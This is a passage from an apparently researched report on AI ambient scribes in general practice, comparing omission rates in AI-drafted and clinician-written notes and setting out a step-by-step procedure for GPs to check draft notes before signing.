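The GPs interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a study of practices before and after they introduced a scribe, described more frequent corrections. Most reviewed and adjusted nearly every summary. Several said that essential information or risk factors were occasionally missing, and one kept separate personal notes because he could not rely on the software. Almost all the GPs had to type the physical examination themselves. Summaries tended to be worse for follow-up consultations, telephone calls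 and patients with several complaints. An adjustment may only change the wording or the reason for the visit, though, rather than correct an error.

#### The 55-practice pilot

The figure that sounds most widely usable comes from a UK pilot of Heidi in 55 practices, which began in April 2025 and ran for 15 months. Speakers at a panel in Birmingham said the scribe got things wrong about one time in ten, according to an audience member's account in The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting*. The article was not describing a published result.

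It is unclear what the 10% is a share of. An error in one note out of ten would be a good result compared with the other audits, but an error in one statement out of ten would be very poor. The pilot's public material doesn't break errors down by type or clinical risk, so the number of omissions is unknown.

The pilot's reported size is also puzzling. The scribe transcribed 2.8 million minutes across "more than 30,000 consultations", which would make the average consultation about an hour and a half long. Some of the minutes may come from meetings, since non-clinical staff also used the scribe, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

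The Medical Republic also suggests that clinicians may be catching nine in ten of the scribe's hallucinations. The panel's figure does not support that claim, which is different from saying the scribe is wrong one time in ten. But the article's main criticism is fair. When a GP corrects a draft, usually nobody records the error, so even a pilot of this size can end without a usable error rate.

### The results by unit

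Only results with the same unit can be compared directly.

| Unit | Source | Products and material | Who found the errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with at least one omission | Taylor and colleagues | One product, 356 drafts from real visits, July–August 2024 | The treating physicians | 18% |
| Notes with at least one omission | Fox and colleagues | Three products, 565 notes on recorded or scripted consultations, June and August 2026 | Language models, strict standard | 15.4% |
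| Omissions per consultation | Draper and colleagues | Seven products, eight acted consultations, August 2024–January 2025 | Researchers with a checked transcript | Median 1 to 6, depending on the product |
| Omissions per consultation | Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 with transcripts, published 2024 | Two clinical experts with a list | About 20 |
| Transcript sentences omitted | Asgari and colleagues | Configurations of a vendor's software, published May 2025 | 50 doctors | 3.45% |
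| Products with any omission | Ha and colleagues | Six products, four recordings, published July 2025 | Four researchers | 6 of 6 |
| Omissions as a share of errors | Draper and colleagues | As above | As above | 83.8% |
| Omissions as a share of errors | Biro and colleagues | Two products, scripted consultations, published January 2025 | Junior doctors and two reviewers | 83% and 54% |
| Omissions as a share of errors | Anderson and colleagues | Five products, 14 simulated consultations, published October 2025 | Graders with a list | 76.3% |
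| Omissions as a share of errors | Fox and colleagues | As above | As above | 23.1% |
| GPs who see errors of any kind often or always | Blease and colleagues | Mostly Heidi, August 2025 | 141 GPs who use a scribe | 32% |
| Errors of any kind, unit unknown | The Medical Republic | Heidi in 55 practices, from April 2025 | Unknown | About 10% |

On these figures, between one in six and more than half of a GP's drafts lack something established in the consultation. The lower figure comes from counts in which many omissions were missed or rejected, and the higher one includes omissions of details that hardly matter.

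The lowest estimate for serious omissions is 2% of drafts, from Taylor's pilot. The closest figure to a high estimate is the 15.4% from Fox and colleagues, because their graders considered most of the errors in the main omission clusters critical. The most common workload in the survey by Blease and colleagues was 26 to 30 patients a day. A GP who used a scribe for 28 patients a day would get a draft with a serious omission about every other day at the lower rate and about four times a day at the higher one.

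## Comparing AI notes with clinicians' own notes

Suppose a scribe leaves a critical fact out of 5 in every 100 draft notes. How worrying that is depends partly on how often GPs leave critical facts out of notes they write themselves. If GPs do so in 8 notes in 100, the scribe may make the records safer. If they do so in only 2 in 100, the scribe probably makes the records worse, unless GPs add most of the missing facts before signing.

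No study has established how often GPs' own notes contain such failures. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes against their transcripts and found material discrepancies in all of them, but the consultations were simulated, so the result can't be used as a rate for a working practice. The same team audited three scribes without clinician-written notes of the same consultations for comparison. They acknowledge that the audit therefore cannot show whether a scribe's note contains more failures than the note it replaces.

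Scribes and GPs could omit information at the same rate and still pose different risks. A GP who leaves the supervisor out of Mr Hall's note may have judged that the supervisor didn't matter, but nobody makes that judgement when a scribe omits something. A scribe's omissions, such as Scribe A's missing diagnoses, can also repeat in every practice that uses the product. But a GP who reviews a draft can add what they remember to what the software recorded, so the signed note could be more complete than either would have produced alone. The comparison that matters to patients is between signed notes written with and without a scribe.

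### Three ways to compare

| Design | What stays the same | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician and the scribe document the same visit | The conversation | The clinician also knows what they saw and what is in the patient's record |
| The clinician and the scribe work from the same recording | The conversation and the information available | The clinician never met the patient and has no waiting room to get through |
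| Researchers match visits that used a scribe with visits that did not | Ordinary working conditions | The patients, the clinicians and the conversations all differ |

When an AI scribe and a GP both write notes on the same visit, the GP's note may include findings that nobody said aloud, such as the result of a reflex test done in silence. A reviewer may then wrongly blame the scribe for leaving them out or accuse the GP of inventing them.

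Giving the AI scribe and a clinician the same recording removes this problem, because neither can know about the reflexes. But the clinician is then writing up someone else's consultation, probably with more time than a GP has between patients. The clinician's note could be better than the GP's own, or worse, because the clinician doesn't know what the GP was thinking.

Researchers who compare matched visits can use real signed notes, but GPs who choose a scribe may differ from those who don't. Using a scribe can also change the conversation, for instance if the GP starts saying examination findings aloud. That change is an effect of the scribe, but without randomisation researchers can't separate it from the differences between GPs.

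### Eleven scribes and 18 clinicians with the same recordings

In April 2026 Ashok Reddy and colleagues published a comparison in which clinicians' notes were better than AI scribes' notes in every case. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs health care for US military veterans, funded the study. Actors played the patients in five primary care cases. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians then wrote notes from the audio recordings, with about three clinicians per case. The clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

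Thirty raters, six per case, scored the notes on the ten-item PDQI-9 without knowing who or what had written them. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) gives the scores for all five cases, out of a maximum of 50:

| Case | Difficulty in the recording | Clinicians | Scribes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
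| Chest pain | Patient and clinician wore masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None added | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient had an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient with diabetes | Patient and clinician had accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. The back-pain score is remarkably low, given that the lowest possible score is 10.

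The scribes scored lower on all ten items. The largest gap was 1.23 points, for thoroughness (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.82), according to *Study: Human notes best AI scribes across the board* (2026), a report from the conference where Reddy presented the results. The gaps for organisation and usefulness were 1.06 and 1.03 points.

These averages depend heavily on one recording, the noisy back-pain case, which contributes more than half of the 42.9 points that the five differences in the table add up to. The thoroughness gap for a GP in a quiet room is therefore probably smaller than 1.23. But noise doesn't explain the clinicians' whole lead, because they also scored 5.6 points higher on the heart failure case, where the researchers had added no difficulty.

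The result may not fully apply to current products. The Hospitalist reports that the study was part of a VHA "technology sprint", a competition for vendors. This was probably the sprint described in Microsoft's *DAX Copilot—AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024), which ran from January to May 2024. If so, the products tested were about two years out of date when the paper appeared.

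The contracts also prevented Reddy's team from interpreting the results for individual vendors. Healthcare IT News' *VA awards Abridge and Nuance AI contract to help reduce burnout* lists winners ranging from scribe specialists such as DeepScribe to government contractors. If the 11 tested products were similarly mixed, a few weak ones could have pulled the average down, and a buyer cannot tell how the better ones did.

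The clinicians did not work under the constraints of a real clinic. The study is therefore good evidence that these 11 scribes summarised recordings less well than careful clinicians did, but much weaker evidence of how they compare with a busy GP typing notes.

### Recordings from a vendor's own customers

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm and colleagues also gave the AI and the clinicians the same material, but the AI notes scored higher for thoroughness. Some of the researchers worked for Suki, which makes the scribe they tested and so had an interest in the result.

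The 97 recordings came from real outpatient visits in Suki's database from October 2024, 20 of them in general medicine. For each one, two reviewers scored the AI note and the outside specialist's "Gold" note without knowing which was which.

| | AI notes | Specialists' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.80 |
| Accurate (1–5) | 3.98 | 4.13 |
| Succinct (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.40 |
| Average of all items (1–5) | 4.20 | 4.25 |
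| Reviews that reported a hallucination | 31% | 20% |
| Reviews that preferred this note | 47% | 39% |

The AI notes contained more of the conversation, but also more text that the reviewers thought unsupported. The reviewers also found hallucinations in a fifth of the physicians' notes, and Fox and colleagues point out that this result reflects the reviewers' standard as much as the notes. Some of those "hallucinations" may have been reasonable clinical shorthand.

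A single specialist wrote all the Gold notes for each field, so the results partly depend on how well five particular people write notes. In obstetrics and gynaecology, one reviewer preferred the specialist's note for 88% of visits and the AI note for 6%. In general medicine, one reviewer preferred the specialist's note for 10% and the AI note for 60%. The scribe may have been worse at obstetrics, or the obstetrician may have written better notes. When Palm and colleagues analysed the fields separately, the AI notes' lead on thoroughness was statistically significant only in cardiology and paediatrics.

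The selection of recordings probably helped the software too. Of 930 visits screened, only 126 qualified. The team excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, whereas Reddy's team deliberately added noise.

Fox and colleagues describe a larger paired comparison by another vendor's researchers, Bergman and colleagues. It covers 385 simulated consultations in five countries, each with an AI note from the vendor's product and a clinician-written note. Bergman's team had both sets of notes checked by an automated reviewer and by unaided clinicians. The automated reviewer found errors in about four times as many of the AI notes as the unaided clinicians did. Fox and colleagues give no matching figures for the clinician-written notes, so their account does not show which set was better. It does show why both sets need the same checker. If Bergman's team had used the automated reviewer only for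 the AI notes and unaided clinicians only for the clinician-written ones, they could have found errors in about four times as many AI notes even if the two sets were equally accurate.

### Four scribes against GPs in Australia

Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, had two experienced GPs document their own consultations. Each GP saw two actors, using cases from the Australian GP fellowship exam that covered women's health, mental health, urgent care, and chronic and complex illness. The GPs typed their notes in Microsoft Word while four commercial scribes captured the audio, each on its own laptop with an external microphone and default settings.

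Three other GPs watched a video of each consultation and scored the five notes on the ten-item PDQI-9. They did not know that a human had written one of the notes. The table shows each rater's average score out of 50 and uses the paper's numbering, in which "Scribe 3" refers to the GPs' own notes.

| Author of the notes | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPs | 27 | 46 | 40 | 38 |
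| Scribe 1 | 40 | 49 | 43 | 44 |
| Scribe 2 | 32 | 48 | 40 | 40 |
| Scribe 4 | 42 | 46 | 46 | 45 |
| Scribe 5 | 44 | 48 | 41 | 44 |

The GPs came last, but the differences in total score were not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Much of the gap comes from Rater 1's scores. Without them, the GPs would average 43 and the scribes between 44 and 46. Foo and colleagues suspect the raters favoured notes resembling their own. For example, raters whose patients tended to have both physical and mental health problems preferred fuller notes.

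The GPs again scored lowest on thoroughness, and the five sets of notes differed significantly overall (p < 0.001). But in the follow-up comparisons, the significant differences involved Scribe 4, the most thorough product, so the result does not establish that every scribe was more thorough than the GPs. The analysis also appears to treat the 60 ratings as independent, although they cover only 20 notes from four consultations. Treating them as independent would make the p-value too small.

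The raters agreed well about thoroughness. Foo and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters separate good notes from bad in exactly the same way and around 0 when their scores are unrelated. It was 0.88 for thoroughness, 0.75 for accuracy, 0.58 for the total score and 0.30 for freedom from hallucination.

These figures are for the average of three raters' scores, which is more stable than a single rater's. A standard conversion gives single-rater figures of about 0.71 for thoroughness and 0.3 for the total score. Agreement was better than in earlier tests of the PDQI-9, where it was poor, perhaps because these raters had all just watched the consultation and knew what the note should contain.

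Agreement on hallucinations was low because raters marked the GPs down for recording things they had thought but not said. One GP told the patient "let's get some blood tests done" and wrote down which tests, including liver function. Another wrote in the note that they planned to discuss alcohol at the next visit, but didn't tell the patient. The next GP would want to know both facts. A scribe cannot record what the GP doesn't say, and GPs get no credit for recording it themselves when their notes are judged against the conversation.

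Two of the five researchers advise Lyrebird Health, an Australian scribe company, but the study had no outside funding. The paper does not name the scribes. Its ethics approval dates from 2024, so they may be nearly as old as Reddy's.

### Eighteen real visits documented twice

The Australian evidence from real patients comes from hospital clinics. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) ran a scribe silently in five outpatient clinics on the Gold Coast before a 16-week trial that began in July 2024. The doctors wrote their notes as usual, so the researchers could compare the AI's note with the doctor's note for 18 visits.

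| Item (1–5) | AI notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 4.56 | 3.94 |
| Organised | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| Succinct | 4.61 | 4.17 |
| Accurate | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| Total of eight items (maximum 40) | 37.06 | 34.56 |

The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. However, one senior clinician on the project team did all the scoring, and the paper doesn't describe any attempt to hide which notes the AI wrote. With 18 pairs of notes, a few generous scores could produce most of these differences.

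The clinician also checked the notes against the scribe's own transcript, and so would have missed any fact that the speech recognition dropped. If a doctor had recorded such a fact, the clinician might even have thought the doctor made it up.

During the trial, doctors edited the scribe's drafts, and the paper shows part of one plan before and after editing. The patient had a history of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger, and the draft advised avoiding antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The doctor kept that line and added that the patient should continue taking amoxicillin daily until surgery. Someone who read only the draft might have stopped the amoxicillin. The doctor may never have mentioned it aloud, in which case the scribe could not have recorded it.

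Human editing can remove facts from a note as well as restore them. The draft plan mentioned a scheduled colonoscopy, but the doctor's edited version did not, perhaps because the doctor thought it unnecessary or left it out by accident.

### 20,302 notes with and without a scribe

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) used notes from patients' records, which included any edits the clinicians had made. The notes came from annual check-ups at primary care clinics in two Massachusetts health systems. The researchers drew about 5,075 notes for each of four groups and matched the patients on age, sex, race and previous diagnosis of depression. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then scored the psychiatric symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas.

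| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Score for negative emotions | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Depression code at the visit | 9% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Antidepressant prescribed | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Mental health referral | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Any of these three | 14% | 17% | 17% | 16% |

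The AI-scribed notes had the highest symptom scores in all six areas, yet the patients' average scores on a standard depression questionnaire were the same in every group. This suggests that the notes differed more than the patients did. Length alone can't explain the AI-scribed notes' higher scores, because the human scribes' notes were longer but scored lower.

Clinicians who used an AI scribe were nevertheless less likely to record a depression diagnosis, prescribe an antidepressant or refer the patient. After adjustment for patient characteristics, the odds of at least one of these were 17% lower than in visits without a scribe in the same period (95% confidence interval 5% to 28% lower). The odds did not differ significantly with human scribes.

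Nearly all of the difference in recorded depression care comes from the diagnosis codes. The AI group had 447 visits with a depression code, compared with 604 in the unscribed group from the same period. Treatment, measured by prescriptions and referrals, did not differ significantly between those groups. Clinicians using AI scribes may therefore have treated depression equally often and coded it less, rather than neglecting it.

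The study also can't show that the scribe caused either difference. The health systems introduced scribes unevenly, and the researchers had no information about individual clinicians. Clinicians who started using a scribe early may already have written fuller notes or coded depression less often.

The matching was also imperfect. In the AI group, 17% of patients had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 20% in the unscribed group from the same period. Previous depression raised the odds of the combined outcome about 21-fold, so small errors in measuring it could affect the results even after adjustment. Castro and colleagues also suggest that automation makes clinicians less active, as autopilot can erode pilots' skills, but they could not test this explanation.

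The study also doesn't measure omissions, because nobody recorded the conversations. A higher symptom score could mean that the scribe included worries a GP would have left out, or that it made passing remarks sound like symptoms. If Mr Hall says the pain is "getting me down", a note could mislead the next GP either by leaving this out or by recording it as "low mood".

A randomised trial could settle the question of cause. The US trial of Nabla and DAX Copilot described at the start was large enough, with 48,349 visits in its two scribe groups, but Fox and colleagues note that it surveyed physicians about errors and did not audit the notes.

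### Why the studies disagree

The results for thoroughness point in opposite directions.

| Study | Human notes in the comparison | AI score minus human score, thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Clinicians with a recording, often a difficult one | −1.23 |
| Palm and colleagues | One specialist per field, with a recording and transcript | +0.43 |
| Memon and colleagues | The treating doctors, in hospital clinics | +0.61 |
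| Foo and colleagues | The GPs who conducted the simulated consultations | AI higher |

Audio quality probably explains much of this. Noise and masks affected two of Reddy's five cases, while Palm's team left out the worst recordings and Foo's gave every scribe a proper microphone. The clinicians in Reddy's study heard the same noise and still averaged 43.8, so people seem to cope with it much better than those scribes did. A practice with thin walls and a busy reception should take the back-pain result more seriously than one with quiet rooms.

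Scores also differed between products. Foo's four scribes scored from 40 to 45 points on the same consultations. Reddy averaged the scores of 11 unnamed products, which could have varied more widely.

The clinicians' tasks varied just as much. Reddy's clinicians only had to listen and write, while Foo's GPs had to take the history, examine the patient, explain a plan and type, so it is unsurprising that Reddy's clinicians wrote fuller notes. Foo's GPs are the closer match for a practice deciding whether to buy a scribe, although typing in Word without their usual record system may have made their notes shorter than normal.

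Finally, raters may treat length as completeness. Suppose Mr Hall's GP writes 60 words that include the ibuprofen reaction, and the scribe writes 250 words that describe his pain, work and sleep but omit the reaction. A rater could easily give the scribe 4 for thoroughness and the GP 3, even though the scribe's note is more dangerous. Palm's results fit this pattern, since the AI notes scored 0.43 points higher for thoroughness and 0.67 lower for succinctness. In Memon's study, however, the AI notes scored higher on both.

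Scribes do not always make notes longer, either. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a study by Preiksaitis and colleagues in which emergency department notes were shorter with AI. The reviewers say this could reflect efficiency or missing clinical content. The only way to tell which is to check the notes against the conversation.

### The comparison that nobody has made

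None of these studies had blinded reviewers count critical omissions in signed notes from live GP visits with and without a scribe. Reddy, Palm, Foo and Memon all compared unedited AI drafts with finished human notes. Taylor Anderson, who led the five-product comparison in the previous section, told Federal Practitioner, in an article on The Hospitalist's site, that current research does not examine the edited note that goes into the chart. This is slightly overstated, because the Danish study rated notes that GPs had approved and Castro's team analysed notes from patients' records. However, neither study checked the notes against what the patient and clinician had said.

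The missing study would need to randomise consultations or whole clinic sessions, so that the same GPs worked both with and without the scribe. It would record the audio in both groups, and reviewers would check the signed notes against lists of key facts prepared as described earlier. It would be difficult to hide from reviewers which group a note came from, because AI notes often have a recognisable style. But asking them whether each fact is present leaves less room for bias than asking them to score the whole note.

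It would also have to be large. If 4% of signed notes in one group had a critical omission and 2% in the other, the researchers would need about 1,100 notes per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if a few GPs contributed most of the notes. Eighteen pairs of notes, or four acted consultations, are far too few to detect a difference of this size reliably.

A single practice can't run a study of that size, but it can save recordings and notes from a few dozen consultations, with the patients' consent, before its GPs start using a scribe. Once they all rely on one, they will no longer be writing unassisted notes to compare with the scribe's.

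## Checking a draft note before signing it

A critical omission in a draft does no harm if the GP notices it and adds the missing fact before signing. Every safety case for AI scribes relies on GPs doing this. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on scribes, calls clinician oversight a fragile safeguard, because a clinician can be formally responsible for a note without being able to detect what is wrong with it.

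### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

A GP can check each statement in a draft, and a hundred-word draft contains perhaps 20. To notice a missing fact, the GP has to recall it from the whole conversation, because the draft doesn't show where anything is missing. Without its allergy line, Mr Hall's draft looks like the note of a patient with no allergies.

Clinicians' memory of a visit also fades, which makes a draft harder to check later. Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, followed 46 US clinicians who were trying DAX Copilot. Drafts were usually ready in under a minute, and one clinician needed to correct them almost immediately, while the visit was still fresh. In Taylor's Californian pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed a quarter of the drafts 21 hours or more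 after the visit. They were filling in a research form, not signing the notes, but a GP who leaves the drafts until evening has a similar problem and may have seen other patients with the same complaint by then.

AI scribes may help clinicians finish notes sooner. In a network of US emergency departments, clinicians using AI finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted or kept for observation, and 6 hours earlier for those they discharged, according to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*.

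### Planted errors in replies to patients

The best-known test of whether physicians catch AI errors used replies to patient messages, not notes. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 US primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the replies contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

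Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors in AI-drafted patient messages, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one fixed all four. Yet PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

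The study classed the errors as either objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. The medicine name and the vaccination advice look like inaccuracies, and the other two look like omissions. Five to seven physicians caught each error, so they caught omissions about as often as inaccuracies. This suggests that omissions are not always harder to spot, although four errors are too few to be sure.

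Checking a note also differs from checking a reply to a patient's message. The physicians in the simulation could compare the reply with the symptoms in the message and use their medical knowledge to see what was missing. A GP couldn't use medical knowledge to work out that Mr Hall once reacted to ibuprofen, but the GP had met Mr Hall, while the physicians had only a message. Omissions in notes still seem likely to be harder to catch than false statements, but nobody has shown that they are.

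### What GPs change, and how long they take

Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, analysed how clinicians at Capio, a Swedish healthcare provider, edited the scribe's notes between April 2024 and October 2025. Two thirds of the 1,295 clinicians were GPs. Some of the researchers worked for Capio or for Tandem, which makes the scribe, though an analyst with no ties to Tandem did the statistics.

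In notes that clinicians edited, the median time between the first and last change was 93 seconds. This is a poor measure of checking because it leaves out any reading before the first change and includes interruptions. Clinicians made no recorded edits to 138,196 notes, 37% of the total. The researchers could not tell whether clinicians accepted these drafts as they were, corrected them later in the patient's record or threw them away.

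In Taylor's pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The wide range probably reflects physicians' habits and tastes as well as errors in the drafts.

Many edits to draft notes have little to do with missing facts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mostly deleted, merged and reworded text. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 edited notes from a Californian health system and counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. The two results are compatible even though insertions outnumbered deletions in the second study, because one deletion can remove a whole paragraph. Some of the insertions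 must have repaired omissions, but Guo's team had no recordings, so it could not count the omissions that clinicians failed to notice.

Editing does not always improve a note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians edited notes written by an experimental AI that had interviewed simulated patients. Independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. These physicians had not taken the history themselves, so a GP checking a note of their own consultation might do better.

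Blease and colleagues surveyed 141 UK GPs who used AI scribes, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. But 16% said they corrected a tenth of their notes or fewer, which could mean that their drafts were good or that they weren't checking carefully.

#### Does checking decline as trust grows?

Delegates at an MHRA workshop, cited by Fox and colleagues, warned of a "reliance bias", where clinicians check a product's output less as it proves reliable. Some physicians interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* admitted trusting their scribe more than they probably should. One assumed the scribe was accurate in languages the physician did not speak.

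The Swedish data show no such decline. Median editing time was 84.0 seconds in a clinician's first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards, and the share of unedited notes fell only slightly, from 42.4% to 41.2%. Clinicians could still have started reading less carefully while making the same stylistic changes. Growing reliance on the scribe is plausible, but these figures can't confirm it or rule it out.

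#### How many omissions survive

No audit found so far shows how many critical omissions remain in signed GP notes. Fox and colleagues did not measure what a signing clinician would catch, and they call a study of this the obvious next step. If GPs missed two thirds of serious omissions, as Biro's physicians did with planted errors, the lowest estimate of 2% of drafts with such an omission would leave about 1.3% of signed notes with one, or one in 75. This is only an illustration, because the two-thirds figure comes from a different task.

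### A review procedure

Guo and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians a consistent routine that starts with the riskiest details, instead of telling them in general terms to review the draft. The steps below follow that advice. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, so the evidence for it is mostly about where scribes fail and what clinicians correct.

1. **Recall the main points before reading.** Do this before the next patient comes in. Clinicians in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* worried that an AI summary could anchor their reasoning. A GP who reads the draft first may remember the consultation as the draft describes it.
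2. **Check allergies and medicines.** These made up the largest group of errors in the study of three scribes. Compare the draft with the patient's record as well as with memory, and check each dose.
3. **Find the diagnosis you gave the patient.** One of the three scribes repeatedly left it out. Check the degree of certainty too, because clinicians in Guo's sample often had to change "due to" to "likely due to".
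4. **Look for the relevant negatives.** Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described adding symptoms that patients had denied but the draft had left out. Add only those you remember asking about. If you're unsure, check the transcript.
5. **Check the examination.** Add what you found but did not say aloud. Delete anything you did not do, since two of the three scribes wrote up examinations for telephone consultations.
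6. **Check the plan and the safety-netting.** Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40% of the edits that Guo's team coded. Make sure that the draft doesn't record a planned test as done. Fox and colleagues found an ECG (a heart tracing) written up as performed when the patient still had to book it, and a later reader would have no reason to arrange one. For safety-netting, look for the symptoms, where the patient should go and how quickly.
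7. **Consider anything sensitive or unspoken.** Participants in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reported that scribes often missed unspoken information. Add what the next clinician needs, and remove anything you agreed to leave out.

These checks take up time that GPs hope to save by using a scribe. One extra minute per note for 28 patients a day comes to 2 hours 20 minutes over a five-day week. Clinicians in the Canadian programme estimated that they saved about two hours a week in total. A GP might therefore do the first two steps and the safety-netting check for every patient, and the rest only when the consultation was complicated. Blease and colleagues suggest extra checking, or not using the scribe at all, when there is an interpreter, several people in the room or a complex history.

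#### The procedure applied to Mr Hall

Suppose the scribe produces this draft:

> Low back pain for 6 days since lifting a crate at work. Spreads to left buttock, not below. No leg weakness, fever or weight loss. No past cancer.
>
> Examination: strength, sensation and reflexes normal in both legs.
>
> Impression: probably mechanical back pain, no sign of nerve compression.
>
> Plan: codeine with paracetamol for 5 days, keep moving. Safety-netting advice given. Review in 3 weeks if no better.

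The draft note reads well, but three things are missing. Before opening it, the GP recalls a lifting injury, no danger signs, codeine, and a review in three weeks. All of that is in the draft, so the GP finds no omissions in this first step.

In the second step, the GP looks for allergies. Neither the draft nor Mr Hall's record mentions any. But the GP prescribed codeine instead of naproxen, and asking why reminds them that Mr Hall wheezed after taking ibuprofen. They add this to the note and to the allergy list in the record.

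The diagnosis is right, including "probably". To check the negatives, the GP goes through the questions they ask every patient with back pain and sees that numbness between the legs and bladder or bowel trouble are missing from the note. They remember Mr Hall's answers and add them. The examination is correct. In the plan, the GP replaces "Safety-netting advice given" with the three symptoms and the instruction to go to A&E the same day. Nothing sensitive or unspoken came up.

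The ibuprofen reaction was the hardest detail to recover. The missing negatives belong to a standard set of questions, so the GP could check for them, and the vague safety-netting was visible on the page. If the choice of codeine had not reminded the GP of the reaction, the GP would have signed a note without it.

### Training, or writing the note yourself

Tim Cooper, a GP who works for the scribe company Heidi, argues that training is the missing safeguard. In *Logging the hazard* (2026), a sponsored feature in Healthcare Today, Cooper writes that safety depends on a clinician reading carefully and that "almost nobody has been trained to do it". Cooper declares the commercial interest. Training also suits vendors, because it leaves clinicians to catch the errors. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, which presents academic and industry views, also attributes missed errors partly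 to lack of time, lack of training and automation bias (trusting software's output too readily).

Critics think a GP who no longer writes the note loses some of the thinking and memory needed to check it. *Artificial intelligence scribes in general practice* (Razai, 2025) describes writing a note as "a silent dialogue with the consultation", in which the doctor selects what matters and what to remember. Razai, a clinical lecturer in primary care at Cambridge, tried a scribe with a simulated patient and found the note so long and impersonal that it was hard to pick out the key information.

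Duggan and colleagues provide some support for both the hopes and the fears about this. With the scribe, clinicians typed a smaller share of their notes (7.9%, down from 11.2%), while the notes grew about a fifth longer, so clinicians had more text to check and had written less of it. One clinician welcomed being able "to not rely on my memory", which is what worries the critics. But typing also takes attention away from the patient. Clinicians' agreement that documentation distracted them during conversations fell from 5.67 to 2.27 on a seven-point scale. A GP who is looking at Mr Hall may take in more of what he says than one who is typing.

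So the dispute depends largely on whether GPs remember a consultation because they wrote about it or because they were paying attention. Researchers could test this by asking GPs to list the key facts an hour after consultations with and without a scribe, then comparing the lists with the recordings. None of the studies described here did this.

Training can teach a GP where to look, but it can't make the GP remember a forgotten remark. The Swedish clinicians had about five hours of onboarding, including a course on using the scribe safely, but Sanmark and colleagues did not measure whether the training helped them catch errors. A reasonable compromise is for the GP to write the impression, plan and safety-netting, which take the most thought, and leave the history to the scribe. A review of ambient voice technology, *For the record*, reports that approval rates were highest for notes that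 clinicians and AI had drafted together. That is encouraging, although approval does not show that a note is complete.

### Design aids

Software can make checking easier, or make it harder to skip. The studies described here did not test whether any of the following aids reduces omissions, so the argument for each is based mainly on how it works.

Links from the note to the transcript let the GP click on a statement and see the words it came from. This should help with hallucinations and wrong facts, but it does little for omissions, because a missing fact has no statement to click on. Highlighting the unused parts of the transcript would be more helpful, but most of a consultation would be highlighted, including small talk.

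**Forced attestation** means the software won't file the note until the GP confirms having checked it, which Ontario recommends. A single "I have reviewed this note" box is easy to tick without reading the note. A specific question, such as "Did the patient mention any allergy or reaction today?", would prompt the GP to think about missing information that nothing in the note signals. If there were too many such questions, GPs would soon tick through them without thinking, so it makes sense to limit them to allergies, medicines and safety-netting.

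Tandem's scribe has a mandatory review period, so clinicians cannot transfer a note to the record until a set time has passed. This makes it harder to file a draft instantly, but the GP can spend the time on something other than reviewing the note. Site managers can also monitor how often clinicians edit and transfer notes.

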